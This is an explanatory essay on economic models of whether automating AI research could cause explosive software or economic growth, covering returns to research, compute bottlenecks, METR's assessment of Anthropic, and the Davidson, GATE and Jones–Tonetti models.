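| Training gains that do not depend on the scale of computing, 2012–2023 | 1.1 times | 0.10 |

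The first row is the most relevant to the loop, because the cost of running AI determines how many AI researchers the available chips can run. Tadepalli gives it half the weight. But it is based on the prices of a few open models over less than two years, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

The last row comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who in 2025 retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that help more as computing power grows contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest contributed a factor of only 2.6. Computing power rose enormously in those years, which made existing ideas more valuable. With a fixed number of chips, this source of progress would stop, so the higher rows probably overstate how fast software would improve in the loop.

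The growth of research staff is just as uncertain. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since the end of 2022, but research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector have grown by only about 23 per cent a year. Using the sector-wide figure, Tadepalli's r would be 4.4. Which figure is right depends on how much each company's progress draws on ideas from elsewhere. Estimates for the whole economy face a similar question about which countries' researchers to count. The periods don't match either, since the staff figures begin in late 2022 and two of the efficiency measures end in 2023.

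### Whether AI researchers would run out of chips for experiments

Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, often many times, which takes a lot of computing power. If the number of chips is fixed, better software allows more AI systems to work as researchers but may not allow many more experiments. The lack of experiments could then limit progress, however many AI researchers there are.

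Whether that happens depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power for experiments. The table shows how much research effort rises when AI labour grows but computing power for experiments does not, assuming the two start out equally important.

| AI labour compared with the start | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
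| 100 times | 1 | 2.0 | 35 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | unlimited |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and the growth of A eventually fades however high r is.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, in 2025 and got opposite results from two measures. When they counted all the computing power that companies used for research, σ was 2.58, so more labour could readily make up for scarce chips. When they counted experiments at the scale of the largest current models, σ was −0.10. An elasticity cannot be negative, but this estimate is indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments. As the largest models grow, each full-scale experiment takes more computing power, so a company with many more chips may still be able to run only a few.

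The dispute is therefore about whether researchers can learn what they need from small test models. If they can, clever AI could choose better tests and get more from each one. If some lessons appear only at full scale, a larger workforce would mostly be waiting for large experiments to run. It is hard to tell from historical data which view is right, because companies have been expanding staff, chips and model sizes at the same time.

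Treating experiments as part of research effort also changes r. Ho and Whitfill considered a version in which computing power makes up about two thirds of research spending and grows 3.7-fold a year. Research effort then grows at a rate of 1.15 instead of 0.86, and Tadepalli's r falls from 1.07 to 0.8. The threshold for an explosion also rises. If σ is 1 and labour has a weight of one third, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by only 26 per cent, so r would have to be above 3 for an explosion on fixed chips.

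Better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, and counting this effect would bring the threshold back down to 1. But the same effect applied in the past, so past research effort must have grown faster than 1.15. Counting that growth lowers r to about 0.5. These calculations assume σ is exactly 1, in the middle of a disputed range. With Whitfill and Wu's higher σ, labour could replace most experiments and the simple loop would be a better guide.

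### Cheaper AI labour and AI that can do more

In the simple loop, A measures a quantity of work, which implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, the work AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can perform, from capability, the share of research tasks it can perform.

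His model treats research as a list of tasks, as Aghion and colleagues did, with σ below 1 between tasks. The number of human researchers and the computing power for running AI are fixed. As software improves, AI does more work per chip, and the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

The next table applies his formula to a company with 1,000 human researchers and a σ of 0.5. It shows how many human researchers would produce the same research output without AI.

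| Share of tasks AI can do | AI does the work of 10,000 people | AI does the work of 1 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 3,600 | 4,000 |
| 80% | 9,600 | 25,000 |
| 90% | 11,000 | 93,000 |
| 99% | 11,000 | 926,000 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, a hundred times as much AI labour adds almost nothing, because people still have to do the other half. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 per cent adds nothing if AI labour is limited to the work of 10,000 people, because the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. Total research effort can never exceed the sum of human and AI labour, which here equals the work of 11,000 people.

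An explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Tadepalli expresses this as two returns, each of which has to be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

The first is the familiar r. The (1 − σ) in the second arises because people concentrate on fewer tasks as AI takes over the others. With Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, halving the human share of tasks raises the maximum research that people could support almost sixfold. If either return is below 1, growth eventually slows, however high the other is. A 2026 model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compares AI research to picking apples that hang at different heights. In it, AI labour is abundant, so only the height that AI can reach matters.

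Nobody outside the AI companies has a full list of AI research tasks. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright catalogued 378 categories of research work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, but published only totals. Tadepalli instead uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

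He then makes the strong assumption that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. He uses the times people took on METR's test tasks to estimate how research hours divide between short and long tasks. His estimate implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work left to people. He attributes 46 per cent of the growth in the horizon to better software and the rest to larger training runs, which a fixed number of chips would rule out. On these numbers, the human share of tasks halves about every seven months.

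The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from their plausible ranges, and both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of them. He does not treat that share as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges cover whatever evidence exists and the data come from past AI development. His more robust result is that efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 per cent of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

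Returns of 1.07 are also barely explosive, because in his model doubling all the research done so far would then raise the growth rate of software by only about 5 per cent. He calculates that a policy that reduced the efficiency returns by about 6 per cent would prevent an explosion, whatever happened to capability.

The capability figure is sensitive to its assumptions. Tadepalli fitted the distribution of long tasks to the 15 tasks in METR's set that took people more than four hours and at most 18.5 hours. Fitting it to tasks longer than one hour instead lowers the capability returns to about 1.4, as does setting σ to 0. Making both changes lowers them to about 0.5. Much AI research consists of projects that last months, far longer than any task in the data.

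Research can also be hard for reasons other than length. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its models match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but lag well behind them in judging which goals to pursue. The measure is also becoming less useful as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

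Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments that need computing power, which makes an explosion look easier. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, which makes an explosion look harder. Some forecasters expect this kind of judgement to drive an explosion. Because the model assumes that people always do some of the tasks, it does not apply to fully automated research, which some experts expect within a few years.

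### Why each round of improvement takes time

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, so every new idea helps researchers at once. But an AI company has to design, train and test a system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time and shows that any date at which A becomes infinite depends on it.

He uses an example that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AIs do research on making computers faster, and each round doubles the speed at which they run. If the first round takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third half a year and so on. These times add up to 4 years, so infinitely many rounds fit into 4 years and speed becomes infinite.

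In general, A becomes infinite at a finite date only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and A grows without limit as the number of rounds increases. The total can be infinite even if every round is shorter than the last. This happens when rounds shorten only as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, like the doublings in double-exponential growth. With a first round of one year, a thousand such rounds take 7.5 years and a million take 14.4. If the rounds shorten slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, infinitely many of them take about 101 years.

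The size of the gains has little effect on whether A becomes infinite at a finite date. On the 1/n schedule, A never does, even if every round multiplies it by a huge and growing factor. On the 1/n^1.01 schedule, it does even if every round adds less than the one before, as long as the sum of the additions grows without limit.

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because training a new model takes at least that long. The rounds in Solomonoff's example then last 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, and 3 months for every round after that. The table compares three cases, with A starting at 1. In the last column, the first round doubles A, the second triples it, the third quadruples it, and so on.

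| Years | No minimum, every round doubles A | Three-month minimum, every round doubles A | Three-month minimum, gains grow each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 | 720 |
| 5 | | 512 | 3.6 million |
| 6 | | 8,192 | 87 billion |

When every round doubles A, growth settles into an exponential, with A rising 16-fold every year. When the gains grow from round to round, the yearly multiple keeps rising (about 5,000-fold in the fifth year and 24,000-fold in the sixth). Growth then stays faster than exponential forever, but A is finite at every date.

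An r above 1 resembles the last column if the AI researchers can use their growing numbers to achieve more in each round. It resembles the middle column if whatever sets the minimum length of a round also limits the gains. Ord thinks equal proportional gains are quite plausible. In his sketch, progress would start at the steady pace of human research, speed up as AI shortened the rounds, and settle into much faster exponential growth once the rounds could get no shorter. It would then level off as the software approached some limit.

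An AI can already rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but designing a better way to train the model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. Ord expects the fast kinds of improvement to reach their limits quickly unless the slower ones also advance.

Growth can be dangerously fast without ever becoming infinite. If AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, companies would make a decade of progress every year, though the growth curve would keep the same shape. Ord's result therefore limits what one can conclude from an estimate of r above 1, but it is little reassurance about the years before the rounds stop shortening.

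Whether A becomes infinite depends on returns and round lengths over the whole future path, so measuring progress for a few years cannot prove or rule out an explosion. Ord treats an r above 1 over some period as weak evidence for one. He suggests that regulators require companies to report their generation times.

### The pace of research at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about a working software loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR's researchers examine its internal records between 12 August and 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they saw data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

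METR measured progress with an index that combines models' scores on many tests. The index for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had estimated 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. After weighing the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times).

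METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. Most of the help came from AI assisting people rather than working alone, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave the polls very little weight, because people answered without much thought and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company equally. The idea production function can reconcile the two figures. If AI alone raised the pace of progress 1.7-fold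 and research effort actually rose 12-fold, λ would be a little over 0.2, which would mean severe duplication or queues for computing power. If λ is 1, the same 1.7-fold gain means AI increased research effort by only about 70 per cent.

The index could overstate the acceleration because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI is best at those. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team did not fully agree on how to interpret the data.

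Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal trade secrets and help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR.

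METR's figures are not enough to calculate r. Doubling research effort raises growth at first whatever r is, even in an economy where r is a third. The index also has no natural units, so if it starts rising twice as fast, A need not be growing twice as fast. To calculate r, an outsider would need to know the growth rates of software efficiency and of every research input, including AI's work.

The assessment does provide some evidence about computing power. If research needed labour and experiments in fixed proportions, and experiments were already the limit, extra AI labour could not have sped up progress. But progress did speed up, and METR's researchers credit AI with most of the gain. This makes a σ near 0 less likely, at least at the present scale of AI labour. However, Anthropic was still adding chips, so the assessment is only weak evidence of how much AI labour could speed up progress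 with a fixed number of chips.

METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. This part of the assessment bears most directly on whether r is likely to fall. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

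Later data could be more informative, because a one-off rise in research effort raises growth only temporarily. If research staff keep growing 2.4-fold a year, about half of the extra speed should disappear within ten months if λ is 1, or about twenty months if λ is 0.5. A speed-up that lasted well beyond that would mean that research effort was still accelerating, as it would if better AI kept adding to the workforce. To attribute that to the software loop, METR would have to separate the loop's effect from the effects of new chips and of AI taking over more tasks.

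## 2026: adding chips, capital and the wider economy

The software loop runs on a fixed number of chips. In practice, AI companies buy more chips every year, chip makers improve them, and a richer economy can pay for more chips and more improvements. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) puts these links into one model. The model has three kinds of technology, each with its own β: the efficiency of AI software, the quality of chips, and general technology, which raises output in the rest of the economy. AI can do some of the research in all three and some of the work of making goods.

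### Two technologies that help each other

Suppose that progress in each of two technologies speeds up research on the other:

growth rate of A₁ = constant × A₂^(s₁) × A₁^(−β₁)

growth rate of A₂ = constant × A₁^(s₂) × A₂^(−β₂)

The exponents s₁ and s₂ are the spillovers. Both βs are above 0, so progress in either technology would fade if the other stopped improving.

Now let A₂ double once. Research on A₁ gets easier, and A₁ eventually doubles an extra s₁/β₁ times. That helps A₂ in turn, which doubles (s₁/β₁) × (s₂/β₂) times more. If this number is above 1, each trip round the loop adds more than the last and growth is hyperbolic. The condition is therefore

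s₁ × s₂ > β₁ × β₂

Suppose a hard technology has a β of 3, like the American economy, and an easy one has a β of 0.2, like chips. The product of their βs is 0.6. If both spillovers are 1, a doubling of the easy technology leads to a third of a doubling in the hard one, which leads to 1.7 doublings in the easy one, so growth accelerates. If both spillovers are 0.7, their product is 0.49, which is less than 0.6, so growth fades.

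### The condition for the whole economy

AI labour in the model is hardware multiplied by software efficiency. The economy spends a steady share of output on hardware, and better chips give more computing power per dollar. AI labour therefore grows at the sum of the growth rates of software efficiency, chip quality and output.

The shares of tasks that AI does are f(software), f(chips) and f(general) in the three kinds of research, and f(output) in making goods. If AI labour rises by 1 per cent and σ is 1, research effort on software rises by f(software) per cent, so software efficiency eventually rises by r(software) × f(software) per cent. Chip quality likewise eventually rises by r(chips) × f(chips) per cent.

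The other two effects work through output. More AI labour in production raises output by f(output) per cent, once the economy has built the machines to go with it. General technology improves by r(general) × f(general) per cent. The economy builds more machines in response to this too, so output eventually rises by that percentage divided by labour's share of income, 1−α.

All four effects feed back into AI labour one for one. Growth is hyperbolic if together they return more than the 1 per cent that started the process:

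f(output) + r(software) × f(software) + r(chips) × f(chips) + r(general) × f(general)/(1−α) > 1

If r is 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general technology, and the labour share is 0.6, the four shares have weights of 1, 1, 5 and 0.53.

| Where AI does the same share of tasks | Sum of weights | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.53 | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% |
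| Chip research only | 5 | 20% |
| Production and general research | 1.53 | 65% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100% |
| General research only | 0.53 | impossible |

The figure in the fourth row is almost the same as the 64 per cent from the single-technology condition. The fall from that figure to 13 per cent comes entirely from letting AI improve its own software and chips.

If AI does all software research and nothing else, the sum is exactly 1, which gives steady exponential growth and no explosion. But software no longer has to pass the test by itself. Even if software's r were 0.83, the estimate for chess programs, automating 3 per cent of the tasks everywhere else would be enough to cause an explosion.

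Chips matter most because their r is so high. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a short account for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the effect of automating a task in chip research at about ten times that of automating one in making goods. The values above give a ratio of five, or nearly ten if chip research is compared with general research instead.

The value of 0.32 for general technology is already in labour-augmenting units, so it does not need to be divided by the labour share. Without that division, the threshold rises from 13.3 to 13.7 per cent.

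### Why growth barely moves until the threshold is close

Below the threshold, the loops multiply growth from other sources. When AI does 4 per cent of all tasks, a 1 per cent rise in AI labour leads to a further rise of 0.30 per cent, then 0.09 per cent, and so on, for a total of 1.43 per cent. When AI does 12 per cent of tasks, the first of these further rises is 0.90 per cent and the total is more than 10 per cent. The multiplier is 1/(1 − F), where F is the left side of the condition, and it rises steeply only when F is near 1.

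The next table applies this to an economy in which population and the number of human researchers both grow by 1 per cent a year.

| Share of tasks automated everywhere | Long-run growth of output (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 |
| 4% | 2.1 |
| 8% | 3.6 |
| 10% | 5.6 |
| 12% | 14 |
| 13% | 65 |

The growth rate doubles at about 7 per cent automation in this calculation and at 8 per cent in Davidson and colleagues' own. It becomes infinite after another 5 or 6 percentage points of automation.

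### How soon the equations reach infinity

The condition determines whether growth explodes but not how quickly. For that, Davidson and colleagues ran simulations based on recent trends in AI.

| Tasks that AI does | Left side of the condition | Singularity after about |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.33 | 6 years |
| 20% everywhere | 1.51 | 9 years |
| 15% everywhere | 1.13 | 16 years |

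(The paper's running text swaps the last two dates, but the figure caption has them the right way round.)

The first case is the fastest, although its loops are not the strongest, probably because software responds to extra research much sooner than chips do. According to the column, the computing power needed to train a model to a given performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, so software efficiency has roughly tripled every year. If software has a β of 1 and λ is 1, half of the response to a change in research growth arrives within eight months. For chips, with a β of 0.2 and 35 per cent growth a year, it takes about ten years. Automating chip research therefore does the most to make an explosion possible, but automating software research does the most to make it happen sooner.

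Davidson and colleagues note that, near the threshold, output might take many decades to diverge. They describe the six-year figure as an illustrative calculation that leaves out bottlenecks.

### What 13 per cent of tasks means

Thirteen per cent is a demanding level as the model defines it, although it might sound like one that office software has already reached. With σ at 1, whoever owns the machines that do a share f of the tasks earns a share f of what labour as a whole earns. If AI did 13 per cent of the work of making goods, its owners would therefore earn 8 per cent of output, or almost $9 trillion a year in a world economy of $110 trillion. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimates in the documentation of its growth model that the main AI companies invested about $200 billion in computing in 2024. Investment is not the same as earnings, but $9 trillion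 is more than forty times that amount.

The sums are far smaller in research, because the condition depends on the share of tasks automated within each field, not on the field's size. Epoch AI estimates that the world spends about $100 billion a year on chip research. AI that did a fifth of that work would earn less than $20 billion a year, yet it would satisfy the condition for an explosion. This is the model's most surprising result, and it depends on assuming that σ = 1 holds exactly within chip research, where engineers also need test chips, factories and time.

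### How much the result depends on r

Davidson and colleagues took their values of r from earlier estimates, including those of Bloom and colleagues. The next table shows the results of changing these values one at a time.

| Assumption | Share of tasks needed everywhere |
|---|---|
| Values in the paper | 13% |
| Software r of 2 | 12% |
| Software r of 0.5 | 14% |
| Chip r of 2.5 | 20% |
| Chip r of 1 | 28% |
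| All three values of r halved | 23% |

The estimate of r for software is the least well supported, because nobody has measured it for AI that does its own research. The value of 1 comes from other fields. An error in it would barely change the threshold for automation everywhere, but it would matter much more for the six-year simulation, in which software accounts for 1 of the 1.33.

The threshold is most sensitive to the r for chips. The value of 5 comes from transistor density, while the productivity of semiconductor factories implies only about 2.5 to 3.3. The model needs an r for computing power per dollar, however, and Epoch AI's documentation uses Davidson's estimate of 5.2 for this, based on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, which supports the high value. It is less clear whether r will stay that high, because chip makers are approaching physical limits that the historical data do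 not reflect.

All the estimates also come from periods when people did the research. AI systems could be better or worse than people at turning research effort into progress. Copies of one model may all pursue the same idea, which would lower λ, or they may share every result immediately, which would raise it. Davidson and colleagues cite Trammell and Korinek for reasons β might also change.

Finally, no task in the basic model can hold back the rest. If σ were below 1, each extra AI worker would add less than the last, although Davidson and colleagues find that automating new tasks fast enough can make up for this.

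### The investment behind the dates

The simulated dates also depend on starting values that imply very high rates of investment. According to the column, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. A dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year, so spending on chips has to grow about 2.5-fold a year to keep up that pace. At that rate, spending that started at $200 billion in 2024 would exceed world output after about seven years.

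The trend can therefore last only if output takes off first. In the model's long run, the economy spends a constant share of output on chips, and hardware at first grows only a little faster than the economy. An economy that started from ordinary investment rates would need longer than six, nine or sixteen years. The threshold would stay the same, because it does not depend on the share of output invested.

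### GATE: automation that depends on computing power

Davidson and colleagues choose the share of tasks that are automated, while Epoch AI's model, set out in *GATE* (2025), calculates it. In the model, companies train AI on more and more effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by software efficiency, and AI becomes able to do more tasks. With the default settings, each tenfold increase in the effective compute used for training adds roughly 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do, until it can do them all. The extra output pays for more chips and more research on chips and software.

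The model also has several brakes that the basic version of Davidson and colleagues' model lacks:

- The elasticity σ between tasks is about 0.6, so human tasks limit output.
- Expanding the stock of chips quickly is very expensive, because the cost rises with roughly the fourth power of the pace.
- Chips can become at most 100,000 times as efficient as in 2025, and software at most 10,000 times.

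The returns to research are almost the same as in the other model, with an r of 5.2 for chips and 1.25 for software. But TFP in the rest of the economy stays constant.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) models an economy in which a planner chooses how much to invest to maximise an average household's consumption over time. In the default simulation, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent a year requires AI to do about 50 to 70 per cent of them.

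Growth in GATE comes mainly from adding AI workers, and σ limits how much they can add. If AI labour is unlimited and people move freely to the tasks that remain, the labour available to the economy has these ceilings:

| Share of tasks automated | Effective labour compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times |
| 70% | 21 times |
| 90% | 345 times |

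In GATE, raising the automated share from 10 to 30 per cent nearly doubles effective labour. If that took three years, effective labour alone would grow by about 24 per cent a year. If automation then stopped, effective labour would reach its ceiling and growth would fall back. In Davidson and colleagues' basic model, 30 per cent is more than twice the threshold above which growth keeps accelerating without further automation. GATE has no such threshold before full automation, and its growth rate depends on how fast the automated share is rising.

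The models' percentages are not directly comparable either. Epoch AI starts GATE in 2025 with about 10 per cent of tasks already automated, a figure it chose to match actual spending on computing. Although this looks close to the 13 per cent threshold, it represents far less AI income than 10 per cent would in the other model. When σ is below 1, tasks that machines do in abundance become cheap and take only a small share of spending.

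Full automation does not lead to a singularity in GATE. Machines can do all the work, including making more machines, but the growth rate levels off because TFP is constant and there are ceilings on chips and software. This is partly a result of how Epoch AI built the model. Epoch AI explains that letting TFP respond to research would bring hyperbolic growth for many parameter values, and that a planner cannot easily maximise unlimited consumption. The absence of a singularity is therefore not evidence against Davidson and colleagues' result.

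GATE's dynamics are also slower because it treats research effort as money, not labour, so better AI does not directly add researchers. The pace of software progress rises with spending to the power of 0.14. Doubling the pace takes about 140 times as much money, which would raise software research from $5 billion a year to about $700 billion. Quadrupling it would take about $100 trillion, nearly the world's entire output. Potlogea and Ho therefore describe a software intelligence explosion, in the usual sense, as impossible in GATE, because software could improve that fast only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000 per cent a year. The loop that dominates Davidson and colleagues' fastest simulation is almost absent from GATE.

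### Whether GATE's own numbers are believable

GATE removes one weakness of the other model by having a planner choose the rate of investment instead of assuming it, but the planner's choice is more extreme than the assumption. In the default simulation, the planner invests 24 per cent of world output, about $25 trillion, in AI in 2025. The planner expects AI eventually to do work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year, so it is worth investing a huge sum to reach that point sooner. Actual investment was far lower. Potlogea and Ho also call the model's growth rate of 23 per cent for 2027 extremely unlikely.

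Three changes to the model should make its forecasts more cautious. In the changed version, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors think there is an even chance that automation will stop at 30 per cent of tasks, and workers whose tasks are automated never move to others. The change to research barely altered initial investment, and adding the investors' doubts lowered it only to about 15 per cent of output. With all three changes, growth was still 12 per cent a year when 40 per cent of tasks were automated, though it exceeded 30 per cent only around full automation.

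Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why real investors spend so much less, including fear of regulation or taxes and doubt about automating physical work, but they do not know which matters most. They still see the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is at least as good evidence that the model leaves out something investors can see. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, acknowledges one possible omission. AI in the model can replace people in every task without extra equipment, but in reality it will probably need robots.

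The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, was concerned that GATE keeps σ constant, although the way people and AI work together is likely to change as AI improves. AI that does routine work for experienced professionals makes them more valuable, but later AI may replace them. Golub suspected that many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if σ changes over time or differs across the economy.

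## 2026: tasks that are not automated, and how soon growth could rise

Davidson and colleagues' threshold of 13 per cent assumes that σ is 1, so that enough work by machines can make up for any shortage of work by people. If σ is below 1, the tasks left to people become weak links, and output depends mostly on them. Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more, because the job involves much more than reading scans.

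### The gain from doing some tasks perfectly

Suppose machines take over one group of tasks. Let Y₂ be the output of those tasks and Y₁ the output of all the others. Total output Y then follows

Y^(−k) = a₁ × Y₁^(−k) + a₂ × Y₂^(−k), with k = (1−σ)/σ

where a₁ and a₂ are constants for the importance of each group. When σ is below 1, k is positive. In a competitive economy, the share of spending that goes to the machines' tasks, s, equals the second term divided by the total.

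If the machines become infinitely productive, Y₂ is infinite and the second term vanishes. The total shrinks to 1−s of its old value, so output rises by the factor

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Share of the economy that machines do infinitely well (s) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

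*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the formula to software, which makes up about 2 per cent of American output. Infinitely good software would raise that output by about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5. If machines did all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be half of all labour and a third of output, the gain would be about 19 per cent with their preferred σ of 0.3 (they give 18).

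The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it understates the eventual gains. If the displaced half of the workforce moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by 48 per cent, even without new buildings or equipment. The extra workers would make capital scarcer relative to labour and more profitable, so firms would invest more. Once capital had grown in step with output, the economy would be 2.7 times its original size. Spread over 40 years, that would add about 2.5 percentage points a year to growth. Weak links keep the gain finite, but its size depends heavily on how well workers and investment adjust.

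### Evidence that σ is low

Economists have mostly estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as a whole. Jones and Tonetti treat those estimates as an upper limit on σ, because firms can also respond to prices by moving tasks from people to machines. The average in one literature review is 0.3, and recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Estimates based on substitution between occupations fall on both sides of 1.

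They also look at what the economy pays for computers. Chips have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of income that goes to information technology fell from about 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s to 3.0 per cent. If σ were above 1, that share should have grown. This is good evidence about machines that get better at tasks they already do, but weaker evidence about AI that takes over new tasks, because automation moves the whole wage bill for a task to the owners of machines.

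Research has weak links too. Computers invert matrices very quickly, as Jones points out, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In 2025 Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2017 chapter on AI and growth with Aghion and Charles Jones, applied the cost-share argument to the idea production function. According to Jones and Tonetti, he suggests that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates research. With σ at 0.5, research effort would only double if AI did half of all research, measured by cost, infinitely well. With r at a third, technology would end up 26 per cent higher. If σ were 0.3 instead, it would end up 10 per cent higher.

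### Seventy years of automation

To put numbers on the future, Jones and Tonetti first worked out how much automation had contributed to past growth. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine at the moment when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The switch itself therefore adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have:

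TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and every other source of productivity, such as less misallocation.

The baseline is the growth of labour-augmenting productivity minus the part that came from people concentrating on fewer tasks. This productivity grew 2.3 per cent a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023. If machines take over a share x of the remaining human tasks each year, that concentration adds x/(1−σ) to growth. With x at 1.7 per cent and σ at 0.3, it adds 2.4 points, so the baseline is about −0.1 per cent a year. If machines account for all TFP growth and capital earns 35 per cent of income, machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

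No statistical office records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate this. For each sector, its Deep Research tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could do and that already existed in 1950. ChatGPT then estimated how much of each task machines did in each decade. By its estimates, machines did 33 per cent of private-business tasks in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023.

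Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950 (or after 1987, for sectors with shorter data series).

| Sector | TFP growth (% a year) | Remaining human tasks taken over each year | Machines' lead over people (points a year) | TFP growth lost without further automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2 | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
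| Agriculture | 3.3 | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 12.8 | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7 | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail | 1.7 | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1.8 | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

The last two columns are minimum estimates. If machines had improved only at a fixed set of tasks, private business would have lost most of its growth. Those tasks would have become cheap, and capital's share of income would have fallen from about a third to practically zero, so further improvements in machines would have added almost nothing to growth.

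The accounting depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, machines' minimum lead over people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the method can no longer show that automation drove growth. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat the queries to get margins of error. Repeating them will show how much the answers vary, but not whether ChatGPT is consistently wrong about what a factory was like in 1957.

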